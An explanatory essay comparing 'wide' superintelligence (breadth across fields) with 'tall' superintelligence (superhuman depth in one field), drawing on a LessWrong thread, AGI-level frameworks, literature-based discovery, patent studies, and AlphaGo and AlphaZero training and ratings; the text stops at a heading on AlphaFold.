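# Wide versus Tall Superintelligence: Breadth of Knowledge and Depth in a Single Field

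## What do "wide" and "tall" superintelligence mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence, usually artificial, that far exceeds human abilities. *Superintelligence*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, reproduces an early definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1997, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This definition requires a system to beat the best people and to do so in nearly every field.

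A wide superintelligence knows and can combine far more fields than any person, but it doesn't have to beat the best specialist in any of them. A tall superintelligence far exceeds the best human specialists in one or a few fields, regardless of its ability in others. Neither quality is enough to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires both breadth and superiority, but either would let a machine do things that no human can.

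### The LessWrong question

The words "wide" and "tall" come from "'Wide' vs 'Tall' superintelligence", a question posted by the LessWrong user Templarrr on 19 March 2023. Templarrr asked whether accepted terms for the distinction already existed. The post received only 15 points and eight comments.

Templarrr explained the distinction using the "T-shaped person", someone with deep expertise in one field (the upright of the T) and a working knowledge of many others (the crossbar). A wide system has only the crossbar. Templarrr described it as having superhuman access to resources but not necessarily superhuman skills. It performs no better, and perhaps much worse, than a person would who had read the whole Library of Congress, Wikipedia and every open professional forum. It is superhuman because no one could read that much in a lifetime. It works very well within the boundaries of existing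 knowledge but does not push them. Templarrr thought that the neural networks of early 2023 were arguably already like this. A tall system, which has only the upright, can do just one thing, but no one has ever been better at it, and it pushes boundaries and invents new styles and approaches. Templarrr considered the two modes distinct but compatible, so one machine could have both.

Templarrr judged the two systems by different standards, comparing the tall one with real specialists, living and dead, and the wide one with an imaginary reader who had unlimited time.

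One commenter said that only depth is superintelligence, and that width is a different dimension that deserves another name. Templarrr asked what that name should be, given that width alone could produce superhuman results. Templarrr argued that some problems in history stayed unsolved because they needed knowledge from a completely different area, and that no human has doctoral-level knowledge of chemistry, biology and mathematics and also happens to look at the one problem that needs all three. A machine with a student's grasp of a hundred subjects might achieve a lot by combining them. The disagreement is partly about the definition of superintelligence. A wide system may qualify if the word means getting results that no human could get, but not if it means thinking about a given problem better than any human could.

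The thread also divided width into generality, which is how many kinds of thing a system can reason about, and its knowledge base, which is how much it has stored. A chess engine has little generality, while an encyclopedia has plenty of knowledge but cannot reason at all. *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, another LessWrong post, makes a different distinction. Horizontal generality means being able to contribute to many tasks, as a calculator or a search engine can. Vertical generality means completing a task with little outside help, as an animal does when it feeds itself. Both terms describe what a system gets done, whereas breadth and depth of knowledge describe the fields it draws on. For example, developing software takes both programming skill and an understanding of what users need, so a superb programmer who knows nothing about users has depth but cannot complete the task alone.

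Another commenter doubted that a tall system would stay tall for long. Either it would broaden itself, they argued, or its owners would combine many tall systems, each in its own field, into a "Tall Phalanx" that is wide in effect. Someone answered with the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else, and suggested that an AI could likewise be very good at mathematics with no idea about the real world. AlphaGo refutes the claim that every tall system broadens itself. It isn't evidence against the weaker claim that a system tall in the right field would do so, or against the possibility that owners would combine tall systems.

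One commenter doubted that depth and breadth can vary freely. Loose sand can only form a slope of a certain steepness, called its angle of repose, so a higher heap needs a broader base. The commenter thought that higher concepts similarly need more basic knowledge to support them. If so, depth and breadth are at best partly independent, and we need evidence to determine how much breadth a given depth requires. In Go, great depth evidently requires very little breadth.

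### A capability profile

A capability profile compares a system's level in each field with the human level. In this hypothetical example, the best human specialist in each of five fields scores 100. A wide system scores 60 in all five, and a tall one scores 300 in field A and 5 in the other four.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist in each field (five people) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
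| Wide system | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tall system | 300 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 64 | 300 | 5 |

The tall system has a slightly higher average, 64 to 60. Its maximum is five times the wide system's, and its minimum is one-twelfth of the wide system's. The ranking by average is also fragile. If the tall system had scored 280 in field A, the two would have tied. Adding a sixth field in which each system performs as it does in B to E would lower the tall system's average to about 54 and leave the wide one's at 60, reversing the ranking without any change to either system.

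Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make this point in general form. To rank minds on one scale, one would have to divide thinking into types of task, weight the types, score the system on each and choose a formula for combining the scores. Every step involves a choice, and for any model that yields one ranking there will be another, about as plausible, that yields a very different one. They conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree along a great many dimensions, with no non-arbitrary way to collapse them into one number. They expect AI to be "strange", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, which is a profile with the tall system's spikes. (The philosopher Susan Schneider's word for the extreme case is "savant".)

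Some comparisons remain true even if the scale or weights change. The tall system exceeds the best human in field A. The wide system doesn't exceed the best human in any field, but it beats the tall system in four of the five. The five specialists outscore the wide system in every field, but they are five separate people. The wide system's advantage, if it has one, comes from combining all five fields in one system, which the invented figures don't measure because they score each field separately.

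### Older schemes

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) instead classifies superintelligences by how they surpass human minds. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), which Templarrr's question links to, summarises the relevant chapter for a reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that divides into parts. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, Bostrom requires the whole to vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

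Templarrr thought that wide and tall superintelligence both fit under what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. That seems right for tall, but wide is harder to place. Templarrr argues that no human can be wide because no one has enough time to read, and a mind that ran a thousand times faster would have enough. A collective could also be wide. Grace remarks that groups often include people with diverse knowledge and approaches and can think more productively as a result, though she adds that a single fast system might try varied approaches one after another. It therefore seems that any of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could be wide.

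Bostrom also separates the direct reach of a form of superintelligence, meaning the tasks it is good at now, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do after building the other forms. The three forms differ in direct reach, but he thinks they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually lead to the others. The commenter who expected tall systems to broaden themselves made the same argument on a smaller scale.

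The scheme closest to wide and tall comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, set out a grid for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They call performance the depth of a system's capabilities and generality their breadth. The rows of the grid are levels of performance and the columns are narrow and general. Leaving out the top row, which is for tools with no AI, it looks like this, with the examples as they stood in 2023:

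| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
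| Superhuman: better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The comparison group includes only people who have the relevant skill, so the standard for writing English is literate, fluent speakers. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. In 2023, language models were Competent at writing short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

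A tall superintelligence fits in the bottom left cell of the grid. AlphaFold is there because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. A wide superintelligence has no cell. A system that reached the 60th percentile of skilled adults in every field would be a Competent AGI, three levels below superintelligence, even though no human comes near that breadth. The grid compares the system with people one task at a time, and on every task some people do better. A wide system might still qualify, because Morris and colleagues allow that a superhuman system might perform tasks qualitatively unlike any existing human skill, such as making high-quality predictions from large volumes of data. Solving a problem that needs forty specialisms might be another such task. But it would have to be on the list of tasks, and they leave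 open what belongs on the list and what share of it a system must pass.

The breadth axis is also cruder than the performance axis, with only two settings for generality against five AI levels of performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this binary treatment, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Such a scale could at least distinguish a system that knows five fields from one that knows five hundred. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents the DeepMind grid as a first step, but instead lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match, arguing that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of cognition nor compare machines robustly with people.

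Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already made a list like that in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as a machine that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", where versatility is breadth and proficiency is depth. They take ten components from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, and give each a weight of 10%. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57%. It got 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge, all 10 for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage.

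This score cannot measure either kind of superintelligence, and its designers did not intend it to. Each component earns at most 10 points, so a machine that proves theorems beyond every living mathematician gets the same 10 for mathematics as one that handles school calculus. Width is capped too, because the knowledge tests cover what educated people commonly know, and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude the pooled knowledge of all such people. Capping the invented profile in the same way, at 100 per field, cuts the tall system's average from 64 to 24 and leaves the wide system's at 60. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage and would then have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile.

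### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

Width and height describe what a system is good at. Whether it answers from memory or by working the answer out is a separate distinction. In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms crystallised intelligence, the ability to apply learned knowledge and procedures, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve novel problems with little help from prior learning. His student John Horn illustrated them with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some have one leg and wear one shoe. The rest have two legs, and half of them go barefoot. How many shoes are in use? Someone who knows algebra can call the number of one-legged patients *x*, write *x* + 2 × ½(100 − *x*), and get 100. A child who has never learned algebra can get the same answer by noticing that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each.

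For machines, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, gives definitions that one could measure. Crystallised intelligence is the performance a system reaches with only a small amount of thought, for instance a single pass through a neural network. Fluid intelligence is the improvement it gains over that baseline when it uses its full capacity for thought. If *P* stands for performance, then

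crystallised = *P*(little thought)

fluid = *P*(full thought) − *P*(little thought)

In another invented example, a model that solves 40 out of 100 problems at a glance and 75 after long reasoning has a crystallised score of 40 and a fluid score of 35 (75 minus 40). The two scores aren't fully separate, because reasoning uses stored concepts, and better concepts may raise both. Cotton-Barratt is mostly interested in how crystallised and fluid intelligence strengthen each other.

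Both wide and tall systems can have crystallised and fluid intelligence. A language model that answers questions on tax law and tropical diseases without first reasoning through them is wide and crystallised. Letting it reason at length adds fluid intelligence in each field. AlphaGo, a tall system, combines the two within Go. One of its networks immediately suggests promising moves based on its training, and a search procedure then explores their consequences before the program chooses a move.

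Cotton-Barratt also imagines two unrealistic systems that separate these qualities. One reasons about as well as the top language models of early 2025, or slightly better, but its training data contain everything that civilisation would know after a few hundred more years of progress. The other would far outdo any human on a broad range of reasoning tests but knows only what people knew in the year 600. The first would far surpass today's specialists in many fields without being an unusual thinker, so a system's height does not have to come from fluid intelligence. The second could reason about any subject, which is the generality that the LessWrong thread distinguished from stored knowledge, but it would know too little to be wide in the sense used here.

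In language models, the distinction is roughly between what training has fixed and what the model works out in use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a circuit for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which eleven o'clock plus three hours is two o'clock. A network that has formed this circuit has grasped a principle and can apply it, but the circuit does not keep adapting to new kinds of problems. Finding a new principle on the spot is a separate ability, and language models of that time were typically weaker at it than people.

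### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and verifiers

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of argument from every field that people write about, which is why pretraining tends to produce width. But the target is always something a person wrote, so pretraining gives no direct signal for going beyond what the writers could do.

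Reinforcement learning supplies a signal of that kind. The system makes an attempt and receives a reward based on the result, and training shifts it towards behaviour that earns more reward. It doesn't need to see a good solution first. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, started with only the rules of Go, chess and shogi and improved through self-play, playing against copies of itself and learning from who won. Pretrained language models can practise mathematics or programming in a similar way. They write out long chains of reasoning, and training makes the chains that end in a correct answer more likely.

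All this depends on a verifier, a procedure that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. The rules of Go determine who has won. A test suite runs a program and compares its output with the expected output, although a faulty program can pass if the tests are thin. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows, but it cannot check whether the theorem is the one that somebody wanted proved. A good verifier can grade millions of attempts with little compute, including attempts that no human would have thought of. Strategy, history and most of the law have nothing comparable, so developers in those fields have human labellers or a model rank the model's answers. In early 2025 Cotton-Barratt attributed the gap between language models and systems like AlphaGo to a lack of clear feedback and to the breadth of what a language model has to search.

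## What could a system gain from knowing every field?

In full, Templarrr's argument for width runs:

1. Some problems need knowledge from several fields.
2. No person can master all of those fields, and specialists who master one each often don't find one another.
3. A machine could have adequate knowledge of every field.
4. Adequate knowledge is often enough to notice a connection between fields and work out what follows from it.
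5. So a wide system could solve problems that specialists cannot, without beating any specialist at their own subject.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gave an example of such a connection in *Grant Sanderson* (2026), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery had found a formula for the spacing of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. At the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he happened to mention it to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from the mathematics of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A system that knew both subjects would not have needed the conversation. But Dyson was an expert in the nuclear mathematics, so we can't tell from the story whether modest knowledge of both fields would have been enough.

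### Undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for such connections in published research. In 1986 he introduced the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published findings but nobody has drawn, because the findings are in separate literatures and the researchers in each ignore the other. In his basic pattern, one literature reports that A affects B, and another that B affects C. Anyone who read both could infer that A might affect C.

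Swanson's first case concerned Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow, usually in the cold, and cut off the blood supply. About 2,000 articles dealt with the disease and about 1,000 with dietary fish oil. Articles on fish oil reported that one of the oil's fatty acids makes blood less viscous (B), and articles on Raynaud's reported abnormally viscous blood in patients (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996, *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*). Swanson inferred that fish oil (A) might help people with Raynaud's (C). Two years after he published the idea, medical researchers reported the first clinical trial to show a benefit.

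The inference could be wrong. Thick blood might be a by-product of the disease, in which case thinning it would not help, or fish oil might have some other effect that made patients worse. Swanson and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser wanted only to draw attention to possible links worth testing. In a later case, they found an indirect link suggesting that the drug indomethacin could worsen cognitive problems in Alzheimer's patients, although direct evidence from clinical and population studies suggested that it protects against the disease.

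They also built software called Arrowsmith to help with the search. The user picks a disease or other topic C, and the program suggests candidates for A. Given A and C, it takes the titles of articles on each from MEDLINE, a database that then held 8 million medical records, and lists the words that appear in both sets. It drops about 5,000 uninformative words and displays the titles that share the rest so the user can look for a real connection.

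Swanson and Smalheiser published seven examples in ten years. In the most productive, Swanson found eleven indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and more than 12 research groups later reported low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took supplements. This is good evidence that useful connections lie unnoticed in the literature, but much weaker evidence of how common they are, because Swanson and Smalheiser don't report how many candidates they rejected. They also say that recognising a meaningful connection takes a high level of subject expertise, so matching words across 8 million records still left the harder work to a person who understood the medicine.

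### The burden of knowledge

Swanson blamed specialisation for the missed connections. When a specialty grows too large to follow, it splits into smaller ones with their own literatures, and the possible links between them multiply much faster than the articles do. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) suggests why researchers keep narrowing their focus. Every person is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. Innovators can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

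Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

To see whether the burden was growing, Jones studied 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999:

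| Trend | How Jones measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Number of inventors named on each patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33, or 35% |
| Age at first invention | Age at first patent, for people who first appeared after 1985 and were then 25 to 35 | Rose by 0.66 years per decade |
| Specialisation | How often a solo inventor's next patent, filed within three years, fell into a different technical class | Field switching fell by about 6% per decade |

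The team-size result is the best supported. It holds in all 36 technological categories and in both government and corporate research. The age results are less certain because Jones had to get birth dates from a public website that matched only about 56,000 of 224,000 inventors, and the matched inventors were not a random sample. He measured specialisation only among solo inventors because a team may change field just by changing its members.

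Jones also compared fields with one another. He estimated how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors with more knowledge behind their work had larger teams and switched fields less. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, and patents on amusement devices averaged 1.41. Yet the average age at first invention was about 29 in almost every field, from furniture to nuclear technology. To explain this, Jones argues that people avoid a field that demands many more years of study unless it pays correspondingly more, so education ends up about equally long in every field, and inventors in deeper fields learn a narrower part of them.

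*Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that a new theory often makes old knowledge unnecessary. Improving on Copernicus's model of the planets meant replacing its circular orbits with ellipses, which didn't require learning the older, more elaborate Ptolemaic system. This is a fair objection to the idea that the burden must always grow, but the patent trends suggest that between 1975 and 1999 such simplifications did not keep up with the growth of knowledge. The trends may also have other causes, such as cheaper communication, which could have enlarged teams even if nobody had more to learn.

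If Jones is right, an AI model has an advantage regardless of how clever it is, because developers can train it once and then copy it, whereas every human student has to start from the beginning. But a model can learn from text only what people have written down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that some laboratory know-how, such as what to do when a protocol goes wrong, is scattered across many textbooks or isn't in any of them.

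### How many combinations, and who works them out?

There are 161,700 ways to choose three fields from a hundred (100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6). A person who has mastered three fields covers one of these combinations. Covering all of them would take 161,700 such people, each with a different three, or one system that knew all hundred fields.

Most of the opportunities counted in these figures are worthless. The figures also understate the size of the search, because each pair of fields contains many pairs of findings. The fish oil and Raynaud's literatures alone contained about two million pairs of articles (1,000 × 2,000), and all of MEDLINE in 1996 contained about 32 trillion. The economist Charles I. Jones compares ideas to recipes. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2^*N* possible recipes. With 100 ingredients, that is about 1.3 × 10^30 recipes, and a machine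 that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

Combinations won't run out, so something else must limit discovery. The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on this idea in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In the model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Each success becomes material for more crosses, so the stock of possible ideas can grow explosively. The paper's main theme is that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to process potential ideas into usable form than by our ability to generate them.

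Suppose it takes one week of competent work to find out whether a triple of fields contains anything useful. One worker would need about 3,100 years to check all 161,700 triples, while a thousand copies of the same AI model could finish in about three years. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the podcast, argued similarly in his conversation with Sanderson that the owners of AI models can apply whatever ability the models have to every problem within reach at once, whereas a human genius makes only a few connections in a lifetime. But copying speeds up only the thinking. If a week of thought produces a hypothesis about a disease, somebody still has to recruit patients and wait to see whether they get better. A wide system that generated 10,000 plausible hypotheses would mostly add to the backlog of trials, unless it could also tell which ones were most worth testing.

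A wide system also depends on what other people have already built, so its breadth helps with problems whose parts already exist. Sanderson's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that is simple enough to explain at school. The proof connects elliptic curves with modular forms, two large bodies of theory that mathematicians developed over a long period after Fermat. A scholar in Fermat's day who knew all of mathematics could not have made that connection, because neither theory existed yet.

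### Breadth among human researchers

Three studies of people bear on whether breadth helps in practice. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined the reference lists of 17.9 million scientific papers and compared how often each pair of journals appeared together with how often they would by chance. The most successful papers drew mostly on very conventional pairings but also included a few unusual ones. Such papers were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited. Teams were 37.7% more likely than solo authors to bring novel combinations into familiar areas. The result favours a little breadth on top of a solid base in one area, rather than references scattered across many.

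Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to whether a paper solved anything. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) used a more direct measure, whether a solver won an open contest. It studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted as contests, involving more than 12,000 scientists. Reviewers judged the entries blind. The further a solver's own field was from the field of the problem, the more likely the solver was to win. This supports the idea that specialists miss answers that are obvious from other fields, but selection may explain some of the effect. Solvers chose which problems to attempt, and a chemist who enters a biology contest has probably noticed something that fits. Companies are also more likely to post problems that their own specialists have failed to solve, which selects for problems where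 the home field's methods don't work.

The value of breadth may also depend on how fast a field is changing. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had been ahead in some areas of theoretical mathematics, and those areas suddenly changed faster when their work reached the West. Generalists did better where change was slow, but specialists gained the advantage where it sped up because they could make better use of the new results.

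These findings are hard to apply to AI. A person who spends a year on a second field loses a year of work on the first, so every comparison between human generalists and specialists includes that tradeoff between breadth and depth. A model with enough training may face a much smaller tradeoff, or a different one. The contest winners were also trained scientists who knew at least one subject well, so their results are weak evidence about a machine with a student's grasp of a hundred. It is also unclear which side of the Soviet result would apply. A machine can read a new literature in an afternoon, which removes the generalist's main handicap, but it may still be unable to use the results it reads.

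### Patel's question about missing discoveries

The main objection to the argument for width was based on the wide systems that already existed. In August 2023, Patel asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast why language models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice when two findings about symptoms pointed to a cure. His example closely resembles Swanson's A-B-C pattern, which two researchers had made work using a list of shared title words.

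Amodei admitted he had no real answer. He agreed that the models had made no big discoveries and guessed that they weren't yet skilled enough. He said biology should suit them because discovery there depends on knowing many things, whereas physics depends more on reasoning to a formula. But the models couldn't yet combine what they knew, though he believed they were close to doing so. On this view, a system that knew every field would still need considerable skill at reasoning before its breadth was worth much.

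The simplest of the other explanations was that nobody had asked. A contributor to the economics blog Marginal Revolution had offered this as a quip in 2023, but found it less convincing by the time of the blog's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025). By then, Patel was reporting that no one had given a good answer. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thought that models fill in gaps between known facts without questioning those facts. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025) reports his warning that the result would be "yes-men on servers". Wolf's view would explain why no model had challenged accepted ideas as Einstein did, but not why none had matched Swanson, who only connected what others had published without questioning it.

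The essayist Gwern took up that puzzle in *LLM Daydreaming*. Human researchers keep thinking in the background, even asleep, and sometimes make an unexpected connection. A language model does nothing between prompts, and in ordinary use its weights are frozen, so it cannot learn from its own ideas. Gwern proposed a loop to make up for this. A program picks two concepts at random from a store, one model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and a second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go back into the store, where they can be combined with other concepts. Weitzman's limit applies here too. Almost every pair is useless, so Gwern suggested that such a system might cost up to 20 times as much to run, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight.

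Sanderson suggested that next-token prediction might be a cause, because the crucial link to a distant field is, almost by definition, unlikely to come next. Patel doubted that this was a fundamental obstacle. He argued that developers could train models on problems that require connecting two fields, and that the models would learn to look for connections because doing so earned reward.

In that conversation, in June 2026, Patel acknowledged that AI had now done what he had originally asked for, citing its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry. He admitted to moving the goalposts by asking for more. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. That forecast rests on AI automating its own development rather than on combining knowledge from different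 fields.

In August 2026, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) took a broader count, using public records of discoveries to look for a change of pace around January of that year. Reports of security flaws in software had risen sharply. The OpenSSL encryption library, for instance, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August, 18 of them confirmed AI discoveries. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, although progress there is harder to measure. Seven records of improvement in algorithms, from chess engines to data compression, showed no clear acceleration, perhaps partly because AI companies keep their own improvements secret.

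Some of these discoveries came from very general requests. Anthropic, for example, described a prompt that amounted to asking its Mythos Preview model to find a security vulnerability in a program. This suggests that the earlier lack of discoveries wasn't mainly due to a failure to ask ingenious questions, and that a model doesn't need a daydreaming loop for every kind of discovery. Amodei's explanation about skill looks more plausible. *Q* offers a related possibility, that the change came when developers began to train models directly against checkable results as well as on human writing.

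But the results are weaker evidence for width than they may seem. Finding a flaw in an encryption library takes deep knowledge of computing and little knowledge of other subjects, so a tall system could have done it. None of the records covers medicine, where Patel and Swanson both expected unnoticed connections to lead to discoveries. The records also don't show how many fields each discovery drew on, so a faster pace of discovery could come from wider knowledge, deeper knowledge, or more computing power spent on the search.

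## What could a system gain from going far beyond humans in one field?

Board games offer the clearest examples of tall systems, because ratings show roughly how far a program exceeds the best players.

### How AlphaGo learned to play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player usually has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences, compared with about 10^123 for chess. No computer could check them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a program that cuts the search down with two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can focus on promising ones. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't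 have to follow every line of play to the end.

DeepMind trained the networks in three stages:

1. A policy network learned to imitate people. It studied 30 million positions from an online Go server and then predicted the expert's next move correctly 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. The best earlier programs managed 44.4%.
2. A copy of that network played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves from games it won more likely and the moves from games it lost less likely. The copy ended up beating the original in more than 80% of their games.
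3. The value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. An earlier attempt had used many positions from each human game, and the network had memorised the outcomes instead of learning to judge positions.

During play, a tree search combined the networks. For each possible move, the search kept the average result so far (*Q*), the number of times it had tried the move (*N*) and the policy network's probability (*P*). It then tried the move with the highest value of

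*Q* + *c* × *P* / (1 + *N*)

where *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1 and the policy network gives a move a probability of 0.4, the move's bonus starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.04 after nine tries. By then the move gets more attention only if it has led to good positions. AlphaGo judged the end of each line by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game. When it finished searching, it played the move it had tried most often.

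The search worked better with the policy network that imitated human players than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a diverse range of good moves, while self-play optimizes for the single best one.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1.

### Learning without human games

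Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a single network that starts with random weights and estimates both the probability of each move and who will win. Combined with a search, the network plays against itself. Training then adjusts it to predict the moves the search chose and the player who won, and the improved network plays the next games. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

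Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They called the new program AlphaZero. For each position, its network outputs move probabilities **p** and an expected result *v*. The search produces its own distribution **π**, based on how often it tried each move, and the game ends in a result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces the quantity

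(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicts the result well, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those of the search. The third term penalizes large weights (θ).

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move leads to strong positions and raises it to 60%. Training then moves the network's estimate towards 60%. The next search starts from this better estimate, so with the same amount of computation it can explore consequences that the last one missed. The network isn't trained to imitate human play, so human skill doesn't limit it. Because the rules of the game decide every result, the network's mistaken judgements don't simply reinforce themselves.

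Silver and colleagues tested the finished programs in matches of 100 games:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the champion chess program, after four hours of training. During that time, 5,000 specialised chips generated its practice games, for a total of 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years of work for one chip. Once trained, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength came from choosing which positions to examine.

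The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. This is true of the learning method, since Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and nearly all the same settings for the three games. However, they trained a separate copy for each game, so each trained program was tall in only one.

### How far above people?

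The Elo system rates players by their results against one another. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 1,000 gives 99.7%.

In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen was still the top-rated human chess player, at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were each 12 points behind, so Carlsen's expected score against either was only 52%. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 for fast games in May 2026. Simple subtraction gives Stockfish a lead of 988 points over Carlsen.

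Subtracting one rating from the other isn't really valid, though, because Elo ratings only have meaning within a pool of players. CCRL's pool contains only programs, while Carlsen's rating comes from games against people. Stockfish 18 was rated 4103 on a different CCRL list, for a chess variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The best programs are certainly far stronger than Carlsen, but we can't be sure the difference is 988 points.

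*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives Elo ratings of 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. A gap that large implies that the older program would win about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero. Lee Sedol won one of his five games against the older program. Five games are too few to rate him accurately on the same scale, but he was much closer to the first superhuman program than that program was to its successor. This suggests that Go left a great deal of room for play stronger than the best humans', and that a system could cover a large part of it within two years.

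### AlphaFold, a tall system without self-play

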